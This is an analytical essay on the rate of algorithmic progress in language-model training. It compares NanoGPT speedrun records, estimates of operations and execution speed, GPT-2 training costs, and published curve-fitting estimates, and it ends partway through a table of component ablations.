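An average also hides large changes of pace within the contest.

| Period | Record time | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2024 to 13 January 2025 | 45 → 3.14 min | 68× |
| 26 January to 13 July 2025 | 3.01 → 2.86 min | 1.1× |
| 13 July to 24 October 2025 | 2.86 → 2.35 min | 2.0× |
| 24 October 2025 to March 2026 | 2.35 → 1.43 min | 3.2× |

The second row starts from Jordan's May 2025 re-timing of record 21, so that both times in the row follow the stricter timing rules.

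Neither of the first two periods gave a good forecast. If the early pace had continued from January 2025, the record would have reached about 1.2 seconds by March 2026. If the pace of early 2025 had continued from July, the record would still have been 2.65 minutes at that date.

At least part of the small-track slowdown in early 2025 came from entrants working on the medium track instead, which is a reason to doubt that they had run out of ideas. Between 18 January and 6 March 2025, the medium-track record fell by 7 percent, from 29.3 to 27.2 minutes, a rate of 1.8× a year, while the small-track record fell by only 2 percent. The medium-track record fell further in March and April, partly because of a compiler option that the small-track rules forbid. Two entrants who had shared in six of the eight small-track records from number 14 to number 21 set four of the six medium-track records between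 February and April.

The small-track record began to fall faster again when a new contributor arrived. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* is by a hobbyist who doesn't work in AI and had been looking at language models in his free time for about six months. He made most of the improvements between July and October 2025. A commenter on his post writes that the contest had seemed saturated after a 15-fold improvement in eight months, and takes the new records as a warning not to read too much into a slowdown. The warning is sound, because a contest with so few active contributors can stall when two or three of them lose interest. METR's estimates of progress per hour of work also show no clear decline after record 19.

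### Fitting a trend to record numbers

Some analysts avoid the uneven calendar by plotting progress against the number of records. *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (2023) reports that improvements in video-game speedrunning records follow power laws in the number of records so far, and that these can improve on the simple forecast that the record will not change. For the NanoGPT speedrun, a power law would be

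$$T_n = A\,n^{-b}$$

where $T_n$ is the time of record $n$ and $A$ and $b$ are constants. If both axes are logarithmic, this is a straight line with slope $-b$.

A forum commenter used the Quandt likelihood ratio test to check whether one such line fits the whole history. At each of many possible break points, the test compares a single line with separate lines for the records before and after the break, and it picks the point where the second line improves the fit most. The strongest break was at record 12, when an entrant introduced FlexAttention. The slope was $-0.80$ before it and $-0.53$ after it, so doubling the number of records cuts the time by 43 percent under the earlier slope and 31 percent under the later one. The commenter posted these results as a summary by Google's Gemini model, which describes the first 12 to 15 records as "low-hanging fruit" and the rest as a saturation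 phase.

A slope of this kind can't give an annual rate, because records come in bursts. To predict a date from the slope, a forecaster would also have to predict how many records people will set each month, which depends on how many people take part.

On a plot against date, the slowdown also comes later, in January 2025 rather than November 2024. Progress was still fast in the eight weeks after record 12, when the time fell from 5.03 to 3.14 minutes, a rate of 23× a year.

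The numbering is partly arbitrary. Jordan lists records 6 and 7 under the same date, and records 22 and 23 came a day apart. If he had merged each pair into one entry, the models and times would be the same, but all later records would have lower numbers and the fitted slope would change. Merging early records would change the slope most, because neighbouring numbers are furthest apart at the start of a logarithmic axis.

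Later records also fit the power law poorly. With $b = 0.53$, the gain from each new record should shrink from about 2.8 percent at record 19 to 0.7 percent at record 77. Instead, the average gain was about 1.3 percent per record from record 19 to 41 and 1.4 percent from record 41 to 77. A power law that passes through record 41 at 2.35 minutes predicts 1.68 minutes for record 77, which took 1.43. METR likewise finds that the average percentage gain per record has stayed steady since record 19. The gain per record over this period therefore doesn't show the saturation that Gemini describes.

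### Choosing a rate

The rate since record 19 is the best starting point for forecasting next year's record, though the pace within that period ranged from 1.1× to 3.2× a year. Comparisons with research on AI progress over many years have to use a rate measured from 2019, because the early records include work done before the contest.

| Annual rate | Period | Assumption | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
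| 6.6× | May 2024 to March 2026 | All the progress happened during the contest | How fast did the record time fall? |
| 2× | January 2025 to April 2026 | Entrants had already applied most of the useful published methods | How fast can contestants improve code that others have already optimised? |
| 1.6× | 2019 to 2026 | Karpathy's run was as efficient as OpenAI's training in 2019 | How fast have methods for training a GPT-2-sized model improved, with the data held fixed? |
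| About 2.2× | 2019 to 2026 | Better data and better use of it had already saved a factor of 10 before the contest | How fast has training at this size improved if progress in data counts? |

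## Fewer operations or faster execution

Speedrun entrants compete on training time, but Gundlach's rate of 1.61× a year is for the number of operations. He can convert between the two because, by his count, operations and training time have fallen at nearly the same rate. If he is right, nearly all of the 31-fold speedup comes from algorithmic progress rather than systems improvements.

### Counting operations

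Analysts calculate the number of arithmetic operations in a training run from the size of the model and the amount of text. Processing a token takes one multiplication and one addition for each weight in the model's matrices. Computing the gradients takes about twice as many operations, which brings the total to about six per parameter for each token. The research organisation Epoch AI uses this rule in an estimate for GPT-2 that Gundlach quotes in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*.

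Attention adds operations that involve no weights. To take in one earlier token, a layer of width $d$ needs about $2d$ operations to compare two vectors and another $2d$ to mix in the result. The gradients again triple this, so the total is

$$C = D\,(6M + 12\,\ell\,d\,a)$$

Here $D$ is the number of training tokens, $M$ the number of parameters in the matrices, $\ell$ the number of layers and $a$ the average number of tokens that a position attends to.

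Karpathy's baseline has 124 million parameters and was trained on 10 billion tokens (Willison, 2024). The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers of width 768, and with sequences of 1,024 tokens, each position attends to about 512 positions on average. Training therefore takes 744 million operations per token for the weights and 57 million for attention, or $8.0 \times 10^{18}$ operations for the whole run. Eight H100s finished in 45 minutes, so each performed about 370 trillion operations per second, or 37 percent of its 16-bit peak.

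Entrants who kept to 16-bit numbers could therefore gain at most a factor of 2.7 from better utilisation. With 8-bit numbers throughout and perfect utilisation, the limit would be 5.3. Even at that limit, a 31-fold speedup requires at least a sixfold reduction in operations, which accounts for about half of the speedup on a logarithmic scale. The true share is higher because no real run reaches peak speed.

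Operations are harder to count in later records because the attention windows are shorter than the sequences. Record 12 introduced sequences of about 65,000 tokens. Full attention over that length would take 3.6 billion operations per token, nearly five times as many as the weights, but a window of 1,024 tokens takes at most 113 million. Entrants also used different windows in different layers and lengthened them during the run, so $a$ has to be averaged over the layers and the run. The GPU also computes some pairs at the edge of the window that the attention rule excludes, because it works in blocks.

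Estimating operations from parameter counts can also give wrong totals. The model only looks up rows in a value embedding table, so counting the table as an ordinary matrix would add about 230 million operations per token that the chip never performs. The formula also leaves out the optimizer's arithmetic, and Muon requires more of it than Adam.

Switching to 8-bit numbers leaves $C$ unchanged, because the chip does the same multiplications in less time. The time saved over a whole run can be small. According to Blockchain News' *FP8 Training Reduces GPT-2 Training Time to 2.91 Hours with H100 GPUs* (2026), Karpathy reported that 8-bit training cut the time for a larger model by only 4.3 percent.

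### Gundlach's factor of 1.1

Gundlach asked two AI tools, Claude and Codex, to estimate the tokens and operations used for each NanoGPT record. By their estimates, the number of operations fell by a factor of about 28 between 2024 and 2026, which accounts for 97 percent of the speedup on a logarithmic scale. All other changes combined made training only about 1.1 times as fast.

He gets the 1.1 by dividing the speedup by the saving in operations, so any error in the operation count affects it. If the tools overestimated the saving by 20 percent, the true factor would be about 1.3. If they underestimated it by 20 percent, the factor would be about 0.9, meaning the latest code uses the chips less efficiently than Karpathy's did. Errors of that size are easy to make because the count has to account for changing attention windows and embedding tables.

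Systems improvements in the record list sped up training by more than a factor of 1.1. Records 6, 7 and 10, which *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* classifies as parallelisation, framework and number format changes, together made training 1.33 times as fast. Record 7, which only upgraded PyTorch, contributed 9 percent.

Systems changes also shortened later runs. In Jordan's list, the time fell from 2.625 minutes at record 32 to 2.483 at record 37. Nearly three-quarters of that gain, on a logarithmic scale, came from three records whose main changes were loading data in the background, combining communication between chips and calculating the loss with 16-bit numbers. One of the three also included a longer attention window, so the share due to systems changes is somewhat smaller.

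Record 2 helps explain why the overall factor is still so low. The early project page on Ecosyste.ms shows that Jordan's code reached about the same loss with 5 billion tokens as Karpathy's did with 10 billion. That halved the operations, but the time fell only from 45 to 31.4 minutes. Jordan's code processed 2.7 million tokens per second and Karpathy's 3.7 million, so execution was 28 percent slower, a factor of 0.72. Multiplying that by the 1.33 from records 6, 7 and 10 gives 0.95, so those three records did not quite make up the lost speed.

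If Gundlach's overall factor is right, execution has become about 1.5 times as fast since record 2. That is 14 percent of the speedup since then on a logarithmic scale, compared with 3 percent when counting from the baseline. The 1.5 figure is net, because entrants have kept adding small components that help the model learn but spend time reading and writing memory, which offsets some of the gain from faster routines.

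Gundlach's explanation is that the baseline's software was already highly optimised in 2024. One of his examples, the PyTorch compiler torch.compile, can't be right, because Karpathy wrote llm.c in C and CUDA, Nvidia's language for programming GPUs. But a utilisation of 37 percent supports his general point. On the medium track, Gundlach finds a larger gap between operations and time, though he started that count after the baseline because he had no token or operation figures for it.

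### The cost of training GPT-2

Execution speed may have improved much more before 2024. The evidence for those years is mainly the cost of training the largest GPT-2, which has about 1.5 billion parameters.

Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's calculation that the cost of training a model to GPT-2's level fell by a factor of about 600 in seven years, or 2.5× a year. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 TPU v3 units for 168 hours at $8 an hour each, for about $43,000. With his later project nanochat, Karpathy trained a model for 3.04 hours on eight H100s, for about $73, and it beat GPT-2's average score on 22 tests.

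In *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, Karpathy credits better chips, software, algorithms and data. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests that the 600-fold improvement might break down into 6× from hardware prices, 5× from learning algorithms, 2.5× from faster execution and 8× from data. He offers these numbers as a plausibility check and did not measure them.

Gundlach tries to isolate execution by using an earlier replication, which Karpathy trained in 2024 for $672. He divides a 2019 cost of $50,000 by 10 for cheaper hardware and by 3 for fewer operations, which gives about $1,667. The actual cost was lower by a factor of 2.5, which would be the gain from better execution. He states the factor as 2.25, probably because he used the hardware gain of 11 from his appendix, which gives that figure.

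The estimated hardware gain is probably too high. Gundlach compares a TPU v3 that performs 420 trillion operations per second for $8 an hour with an H100 that performs 1,979 trillion for $3.44. An H100 reaches 1,979 trillion only with 8-bit numbers, or with 16-bit numbers and sparsity, a mode in which the chip skips half the multiplications because their weights are zero. Karpathy used ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, for which the peak is about 990 trillion. Using that peak halves the hardware gain to 5.5 and doubles the factor left for execution to 4.5.

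The result also depends on how many passes OpenAI made over GPT-2's training text. Gundlach assumes ten. He rejects 20 because it would push the execution factor below 1, but with the corrected hardware gain the factor stays above 1. Epoch considers 12 the most credible number because it comes from a paper whose writers had been in touch with GPT-2's authors. The last two rows below use Epoch's estimate of 10.7 billion tokens per pass and 30 billion tokens for Karpathy's replication.

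| 2019 cost in dollars | Hardware gain | Passes through the text | Saving in operations | Left for execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 11 | 10 | 3 | 2.25× |
| 50,000 | 5.5 | 10 | 3 | 4.5× |
| 43,000 | 5.5 | 10 | 3 | 3.9× |
| 43,000 | 5.5 | 12 | 4.3 | 2.7× |
| 43,000 | 5.5 | 20 | 7.1 | 1.6× |

The last column shows roughly how much utilisation rose. OpenAI's run reached about 14 percent of the TPUs' peak speed with 12 passes and about 24 percent with 20. At Gundlach's rental price, Karpathy's replication reached 39 percent of the H100s' peak, close to the 37 percent of his smaller run.

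A commenter on Byrnes's post doubts that execution improved tenfold, because TPUs can run large matrix multiplications at about 95 percent of peak and recent GPUs at about 60 percent. By that standard, even 24 percent is poor for 2019, though the commenter grants that OpenAI's code may have been inefficient. A factor of 2 to 4 seems the most reasonable estimate for 2019 to 2024. Gundlach warns that the prices and the number of passes could each be off by a factor of four, so the gain could be much smaller or larger.

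### Why Whitfill's estimate is so much higher

METR contrasts a cost reduction of about 75× from Gundlach's analysis with Parker Whitfill's estimate of a 707× speedup on fixed hardware. The figures differ roughly tenfold, but they cover different improvements. The 75× appears to be $50,000 divided by $672. If so, it includes cheaper hardware and ends with the 2024 replication, before any of the speedrun's gains. Whitfill's figure includes those gains but excludes hardware improvements.

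According to METR, Whitfill and Gundlach roughly agree that the number of operations needed fell by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year. Over seven years, that compounds to a factor of 27 to 41, which leaves a factor of 17 to 26 in Whitfill's total for faster execution. The cost comparison gives only a factor of 2 to 4 for execution up to 2024, and Gundlach's count adds a further factor of 1.1 after that.

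Much of the gap probably comes from running 2019 methods on a modern chip. Whitfill's total includes the switch to 16-bit numbers, and an H100 performs ordinary 32-bit arithmetic at about a fifteenth of its 16-bit speed. If Whitfill's starting point was a 32-bit program, the switch alone could account for a factor of up to 15. OpenAI could not have gained that much from it, because its TPUs already multiplied 16-bit numbers in 2019.

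The 707× is still a sensible estimate of how much longer a 2019-style program would take on today's chips, but multiplying it by the improvement in hardware overstates the total fall in cost. With a hardware gain of 5.5×, the product is about 3,900×, while Karpathy found a fall of 600×, even with the help of better data. Nanochat trains a larger model to a different target, so the two totals need not match exactly, but part of the excess comes from counting the same gain twice.

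### Work that keeps utilisation level

Byrnes traces this double counting to data movement, which takes up a larger share of training time as chips get faster and companies connect more of them. Utilisation then falls unless engineers rewrite the code. He imagines a company that trains at 60 percent utilisation, buys more chips and drops to 40 percent. Its engineers then make training 1.5 times as fast on the new machines by bringing utilisation back to 60 percent, but a year-to-year comparison shows the same utilisation and more chips. An analyst who counts the 1.5 as software progress and also counts the full increase in chips has counted the 1.5 twice.

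Published figures for large training runs fit this account. A reader's comment under the post, which Claude mostly wrote, lists 30 percent utilisation on a single GPU in 2019, 46 percent on about 6,000 TPUs in 2022 and 39 percent on 32,000 H100s in 2025. The highest figure on the list is 55 percent. The runs come from different companies and differ in many ways, but the figures show no steady rise that could have driven years of progress.

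On fixed hardware, engineers' work shows up as a speedup. Byrnes guesses that this work could make the code 20× faster when the first version is hasty, and perhaps 3× faster when the engineers start many months later. Whitfill's 17× to 26× for execution is about what one would expect after a hasty first version. Karpathy's baseline was well tuned, so later entrants had much less to gain.

Byrnes also argues that such gains can't continue indefinitely on one type of chip, because utilisation can't exceed 100 percent and a number can't have fewer than one bit. Extending Whitfill's 2.6× a year into the future therefore means assuming that execution can speed up by another factor of about 20, which is impossible on an H100 that already runs at around 40 percent of its 16-bit peak.

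### Fixed costs in shorter runs

In the speedrun, faster execution may still account for more of the gains as the runs get shorter. Some work, such as loading the first data, takes about the same time no matter how little arithmetic the training needs. In record 33, an entrant moved data loading into the background and used a longer attention window, and the two changes together cut the time by 3.6 seconds, or 2.3 percent. The same saving would have been 0.1 percent of Karpathy's 45-minute run, too little to be worth the effort.

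Suppose a run has two seconds of fixed overhead. That is less than 0.1 percent of a 45-minute run, 5 percent of the 39.9-second record and 30 percent of the 6.7 seconds that Brunborg claims. Halving the operations would make the 45-minute run almost exactly twice as fast, but the 6.7-second run only about 1.5 times as fast. Time would then understate algorithmic progress. Gundlach recommends measuring operations and the amount of training data instead.

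## Comparison with estimates drawn from published papers

Most researchers who study algorithmic progress already count operations, as Gundlach recommends, but they take their figures from published models instead of contest records. The best-known estimate is that the operations needed to reach a fixed quality fall by a factor of about 2.8 a year. Gundlach gets 1.6 from the NanoGPT speedrun. Over seven years, these rates compound to about 1,350× and 27×.

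### Separating scale from time

To measure progress from papers, researchers collect as many models as they can and note each one's training compute, publication date and test score. Newer models usually score better, but their developers also spent more compute on them. The researchers therefore fit a curve that predicts the score from both compute and date, and use the effect of the date to estimate the rate of progress.

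Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, did this for language models published between 2012 and 2023. They collected more than 400 models, mostly from about 200 papers, and 231 of these came with all the information they needed. Each model had a test result on one of three standard texts, two from Wikipedia and one called the Penn Treebank. Most of the results came from the papers, but Ho and colleagues tested 25 models themselves. Slightly simplified, their curve is

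$$L = \frac{A}{M^{\alpha}}\,e^{-\gamma (Y-Y_0)} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\,e^{-\delta (Y-Y_0)}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $M$ the number of parameters, $D$ the amount of training text and $Y$ the publication year, counted from a reference year $Y_0$. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how much a larger model and more text help, while $\gamma$ and $\delta$ measure how much each part of the loss falls per year when the size stays the same. Training operations are proportional to $M \times D$, so the halving time is

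$$h = \frac{\ln 2}{\gamma/\alpha + \delta/\beta}$$

With the central values from the fit, $\gamma/\alpha$ is 0.06 and $\delta/\beta$ is 0.90, which gives a halving time of 8.7 months. Ho and colleagues also refitted the curve to random resamplings of their data and got a median of 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval from 4.5 to 14.3.

The version that Ho and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference still gives a halving time of about 8 months, but with a 90 percent interval of 2 to 22 months. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* attributes the wider interval to updated data. As annual rates, the earlier interval is 1.8× to 6.3× and the later one is 1.5× to 64×. Only the later interval includes the speedrun's halving time of about 17 months.

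An older estimate comes from retraining models instead of fitting a curve. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown reimplemented well-known image classifiers and counted the operations each needed to match AlexNet, the best model of 2012. By 2019 the number of operations had fallen by a factor of 44, or 1.7× a year. Like a speedrun, their method uses one target and one set of images, and their rate is much closer to the speedrun's 1.6× than to 2.8×.

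### Higher estimates from 2025

Language models soon outgrow any single test, which makes it hard to follow them for long. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get around this by combining 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They give each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty on one common scale, so that a model scores 50 percent when the two are equal. They then assume that

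$$\text{capability} = k \ln F + b$$

where $F$ is the number of training operations and $b$ the quality of the methods and data. To find $k$, they compare models of different sizes that Meta trained with the same recipe. The average $k$ is 0.168, and among the most capable models $b$ rises by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6, each year.

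This estimate depends heavily on $k$, which comes from three families of four models each. The Llama 2 models give a $k$ of 0.20 and progress of 4× a year, while the Llama 3.1 models give 0.12 and 20×. With the confidence intervals included, the range is 1× to 50× a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but found no good reason to leave it out.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the highest estimate here, 16× to 60× a year for 2023 to 2025. Scher measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. He draws a line through the models that were the most compute-efficient of their time. Like a list of speedrun records, this method selects extremes, so a model looks like a breakthrough if someone underestimates its compute.

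Short intervals between models can produce absurd annual rates. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which appeared about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. Repeating that fivefold gain every month for a year would give a gain of $5^{12}$, or about 244 million. Scher's range isn't based on such outliers, but a commenter on his post still thinks it is too high, partly because developers of later models are more likely to have tuned them to the benchmarks.

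| Estimate | Period | What counts as progress | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained image classifiers | 2012–2019 | Training methods, with the images held fixed | 1.7× |
| NanoGPT speedrun | 2019–2026 | Training methods for a GPT-2-sized model, with the data held fixed | 1.6× |
| Loss on standard texts | 2012–2023 | Methods and data in pre-training | 2.8× (1.5× to 64×) |
| Combined benchmarks | up to 2025 | Methods and data, with some post-training | 6× (1× to 50×) |
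| Catch-up to existing models | 2023–2025 | Methods and data, with post-training | 16× to 60× |

Pre-training is the main phase, in which a model learns to predict text. In the later stages, called post-training, developers teach it to follow instructions or work through problems step by step. Anson Ho, the lead author on both curve-fitting papers, wrote the Epoch AI post. His own guess, which includes post-training, is 10× a year, with an 80 percent range from 2× to 50×.

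### Errors that fixed conditions remove

Published test results are often not comparable, because researchers prepare the text differently. Ho and colleagues work with perplexity, which is $e^L$, the number of equally likely options that would make prediction just as hard. They estimate that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10 percent. For one older model, switching from whole words to pieces of words lowered it by about 30 percent, about as much as 3.4 years of progress would. But when they added vocabulary size to their curve, the halving time changed only slightly, to 8.0 months, probably because most models tested on the same text have similar vocabularies. The NanoGPT speedrun avoids this problem because everyone uses the same tokens and validation text.

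Compute is also uncertain, because the papers for about 90 models in the dataset don't report how many passes the model made through its training text. When Ho and colleagues counted repeated text and left those models out, the halving time fell to 3.5 months, or 11× a year, compared with 9.1 months, or 2.5× a year, when they kept them and assumed a single pass. Speedrun logs give the exact time and hardware, which removes this uncertainty from a rate based on training time. They only reduce it for a rate based on operations, since Gundlach had to estimate the operations of each record.

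The training text matters even more. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to a model's training data, without increasing the total amount, cut its perplexity on Wikipedia articles from 8.27 to 5.59. That equals 3.7 years of algorithmic progress at the rate they estimate. They think GPT-2 scored worse because its developers left Wikipedia out of its training data. A later model trained on Wikipedia could therefore match GPT-2 on this test with much less compute, even if its methods were no better.

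This may help explain why the compute needed to match GPT-2 appears to fall so quickly. In a simpler analysis without the curve, Ho and colleagues looked at how much compute later models needed to match a given older one. That amount fell by 4.1× a year for GPT-2 but only 1.7× a year for Megatron-LM. Speedrun rules keep the text the same for every entrant, but OpenAI's text in 2019 still differed from Karpathy's in 2024, so the problem returns when Gundlach counts from 2019.

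A speedrun offers little protection against uneven tuning. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, point out that researchers long considered the simple optimizer SGD much worse than Adam for training transformers such as GPT-2, but the gap turned out to be very small with the right settings. Papers that compare a carefully tuned new method with a poorly tuned old one therefore exaggerate progress. The speedrun compares a baseline that Karpathy had not fully tuned with code that dozens of people have refined for two years. AlgoPerf guards against this problem better because it limits tuning.

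### Better methods at better-funded companies

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* fits its curve as if all models from the same year used equally good methods. But some developers have better methods than others, and this may affect how much compute and data they use. Whitfill (2025) shows in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this can bias the estimate of progress in either direction.

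If the developers with the most data also have the best methods, the fit attributes the effect of the methods to the data, so it overestimates the value of scale and underestimates progress over time. But a company with much better methods may decide that it can beat its rivals without collecting more data. If that is common, models trained on less data will do surprisingly well, and the fit will underestimate the value of scale and overestimate progress.

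Whitfill simulated both cases using the dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues and a true rate of 45 percent a year. The fitted rate was 16.5 percent when the correlation between the amount of data and the quality of the methods was 0.5, and 93 percent when it was −0.5. He warns that these figures depend on how much he let the quality of the methods vary.

Some evidence suggests that the published rate is too high. The exponent for data, $\beta$, is about 0.37 in experiments that hold the methods fixed, but 0.04 in the curve of Ho and colleagues. Because the halving-time formula divides by $\beta$, Whitfill's rough first estimate is that Ho and colleagues overstate progress by a factor of nine. Dividing the whole logarithmic growth rate by nine would reduce 2.8× a year to 1.12×. Dividing it by 2.2 would be enough to match the speedrun's 1.6×.

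The ninefold figure may itself be too high. Anson Ho and colleagues attribute the low exponent to the range of model sizes in their data, and show that their curve's slope is similar to the experimental one over much of this range. Whitfill accepts that many other differences could contribute. Still, Ho calls the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

A speedrun avoids this bias because entrants run the old and new code on the same data and hardware. They can measure the saving directly, without estimating how much extra scale would have helped. Whitfill recommends experiments for this reason, though a speedrun tests only a single model size and target.

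### Progress that contest records miss

The papers cover the switch from recurrent networks to transformers, which happened before the speedrun began. Most language models were recurrent networks until transformers appeared in 2017. Recurrent networks read text one token at a time and carry forward a summary of what they have read. Ho and colleagues estimate that transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. They estimate a total gain of about 22,000× from 2014 to 2023, although they never observed a gain that large between actual models. Without the transformer's contribution, the annual rate would fall from 2.8× to about 2.3×.

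The NanoGPT rules allow new model families, but the incentives discourage them. A new design has to suit the H100 and beat highly tuned code within a run of a minute or two, so one that needs a longer run to show its advantage would never set a record.

Speedruns also leave out post-training, because they stop when the model predicts text well enough. Epoch AI lists estimates that individual post-training methods are equivalent to 5 to 30 times more training compute, and that early reasoning models gained the equivalent of about 10 times more on some science and mathematics tests. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* excludes these gains too. Benchmark studies include part of these gains but can't measure them well, because companies rarely publish how much compute they use for post-training.

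Unpublished methods are a similar case. When companies release models without describing how they trained them, speedrun entrants can't copy the methods, but the models' benchmark scores still reflect them. Outsiders can include these models in an estimate if they can work out the training compute. Ho and colleagues could do this only for models with published sizes, which excludes much of the recent work at the largest companies. If those companies have made large private gains, the 2.8× and 1.6× figures both omit most of them.

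### How much better data contributed

Better data is the easiest omission to quantify. Gundlach estimates that it gave a tenfold gain, which brings his annual rate to about 2.2×. For this estimate, he assumes that OpenAI trained the smallest GPT-2 on 100 billion tokens, counting repeated passes. Karpathy's version reached the same score on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test about how a passage continues, with fewer than 10 billion tokens.

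For the largest GPT-2, the same comparison gives a factor of only 3 to 4. The tenfold gain also combines better text with better use of it. Gundlach suspects that better text alone accounts for a factor of 2 to 4, and that the rest came from avoiding repetition and matching the amount of text to model size.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, provide an independent check. They retrained small models with public recipes and datasets from different years, and found that data from 2025 was 12.0 times as efficient as data from 2019. Better recipes improved efficiency by a factor of 3.7. Their compute budget of $10^{19}$ operations was close to the $8 \times 10^{18}$ of Karpathy's baseline.

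The figure of 12.0 supports Gundlach's total, but the figure depends on the test used. Losses on different texts aren't comparable, so Patel and Han scored their models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. Models trained on the Pile did worse on these than models trained on the 2019 data, although the Pile's creators had added scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions. A test of legal or programming knowledge might well have reversed that result.

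Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from better data at at most 3× and call even that highly uncertain. They rely on a large comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another, at budgets 10 to 1,000 times as large as Patel and Han's. The creators of the best dataset in that comparison claimed a factor of 10.

The gains from data and methods may also overlap. Patel and Han's separate gains of 12.0× and 3.7× multiply to 44×, but when they changed the data and the recipe together, the gain was only 1.57× a year, or 15× over six years. They describe the two gains as mostly independent because adding the separate effects explains 88 percent of the variation in test scores, but that does not mean the compute savings multiply. If the speedrun's 30× and the tenfold data gain overlapped to the same degree, the total would be about 100× instead of 300×.

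| Gain added for data | Total gain since 2019 | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30× | 1.63× |
| 3× | 90× | 1.90× |
| 10×, with the overlap above | 100× | 1.93× |
| 10× | 300× | 2.26× |
| 30× | 900× | 2.64× |
| 45× | 1,350× | 2.80× |

The 3× and 30× rows also cover Gundlach's uncertainty about how many passes OpenAI made through its text. A factor-of-ten error in the data gain changes the annual rate only from 1.9× to 2.6×. The tenfold figure is reliable enough to show that data matters, but not to choose between 1.9× and 2.3×.

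### Whether 1.6× contradicts 2.8×

The two rates are compatible because they cover different kinds of progress. Adding a plausible gain from data raises the speedrun's rate to between 1.9× and 2.3×, and removing the switch to transformers lowers the published rate to about 2.3×. This agreement is weak evidence that either figure is right, since almost any speedrun result is compatible with an interval from 1.5× to 64× a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* makes a similar point about three estimates with halving times of 6 to 8 months. Byrnes argues that they describe quite different things, and that one of them describes the cost of running models, not training them.

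The speedrun is evidence against the stronger claim that better methods alone made small transformers 2.8× as efficient every year after 2019. At that rate, with the data fixed and utilisation roughly constant, training time would have fallen from Karpathy's 45 minutes to 2 seconds by March 2026. The record was 86 seconds, and even the 6.7 seconds that Brunborg claims for October 2026 is more than three times the 2 seconds expected by March. The published rate could still hold for larger models, because Ho and colleagues include training runs with over a thousand times the compute of a speedrun, and some methods save more as the compute budget grows.

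## Whether the gains hold for larger models

Suppose three new methods each halve the compute needed to reach the NanoGPT target. All three would set about the same record, but they could be worth very different amounts to a company that trains larger models. The gains in this table are invented:

| Operations used for training | Constant gain | Growing gain | Gain tuned to one size |
|---|---|---|---|
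| $10^{18}$ | 2× | 2× | 2× |
| $10^{20}$ | 2× | 4× | 1.1× |
| $10^{22}$ | 2× | 8× | 0.9× |

At $10^{22}$ operations, the method with the growing gain saves seven-eighths of the compute, while the one tuned to a small model needs 11 percent more compute than the method it replaced. A gain that appears at only one size often comes from a setting, such as the learning rate, that happens to suit a 124-million-parameter model trained for 1,400 steps.

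Scale-dependent gains can shrink as well as grow with more compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* mentions data filtering as a possible example of shrinking gains. Filtering the training text helps at small compute budgets, but *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* claims that with enough compute it is best not to filter.

### Why some gains grow with compute

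In experiments, a model's loss usually falls as a power of the training compute $C$:

$$L = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

$E$ is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. $A$ and $\alpha$ depend on the training method. If a new method uses $C$ operations, an old method needs $g$ times as many to reach the same loss, where

$$g(C) = \left(\frac{A_{\text{old}}}{A_{\text{new}}}\right)^{1/\alpha_{\text{old}}} C^{\,\alpha_{\text{new}}/\alpha_{\text{old}}-1}$$

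The gain is the same at every $C$ if the two exponents are equal, and it grows with $C$ if the new method has the larger exponent.

Gundlach and colleagues measured these exponents for transformers and for LSTMs, the main type of recurrent network before transformers. They trained models with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters on the same web text and tuned the learning rate separately for each type. The exponent was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern transformers. By the formula above, every tenfold increase in compute makes the transformer's advantage about 2.4 times as large. At around $10^{15}$ operations, the modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. Extrapolation to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, a typical budget for a large model in 2023, gives a 352-fold efficiency gain from the switch from LSTMs to early transformers alone.

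The other large gain in their analysis that depends on scale comes from dividing compute better between model size and training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most of any extra compute on a larger model. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that the amount of text should grow roughly in proportion to model size. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the gain from switching to the newer advice. It gives 3.7× at $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, but 1.0×, or no gain, at the $8 \times 10^{18}$ operations of Karpathy's NanoGPT baseline. A speedrun at that scale therefore could not have revealed one of the most valuable discoveries of the period.

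### Removing one innovation at a time

To measure other innovations, Gundlach and colleagues took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an older one. They retuned the learning rate after each replacement and compared how much compute the models needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer | Normalisation after each layer | 1.87× |
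| AdamW optimizer | SGD optimizer | 1.67× |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17× |
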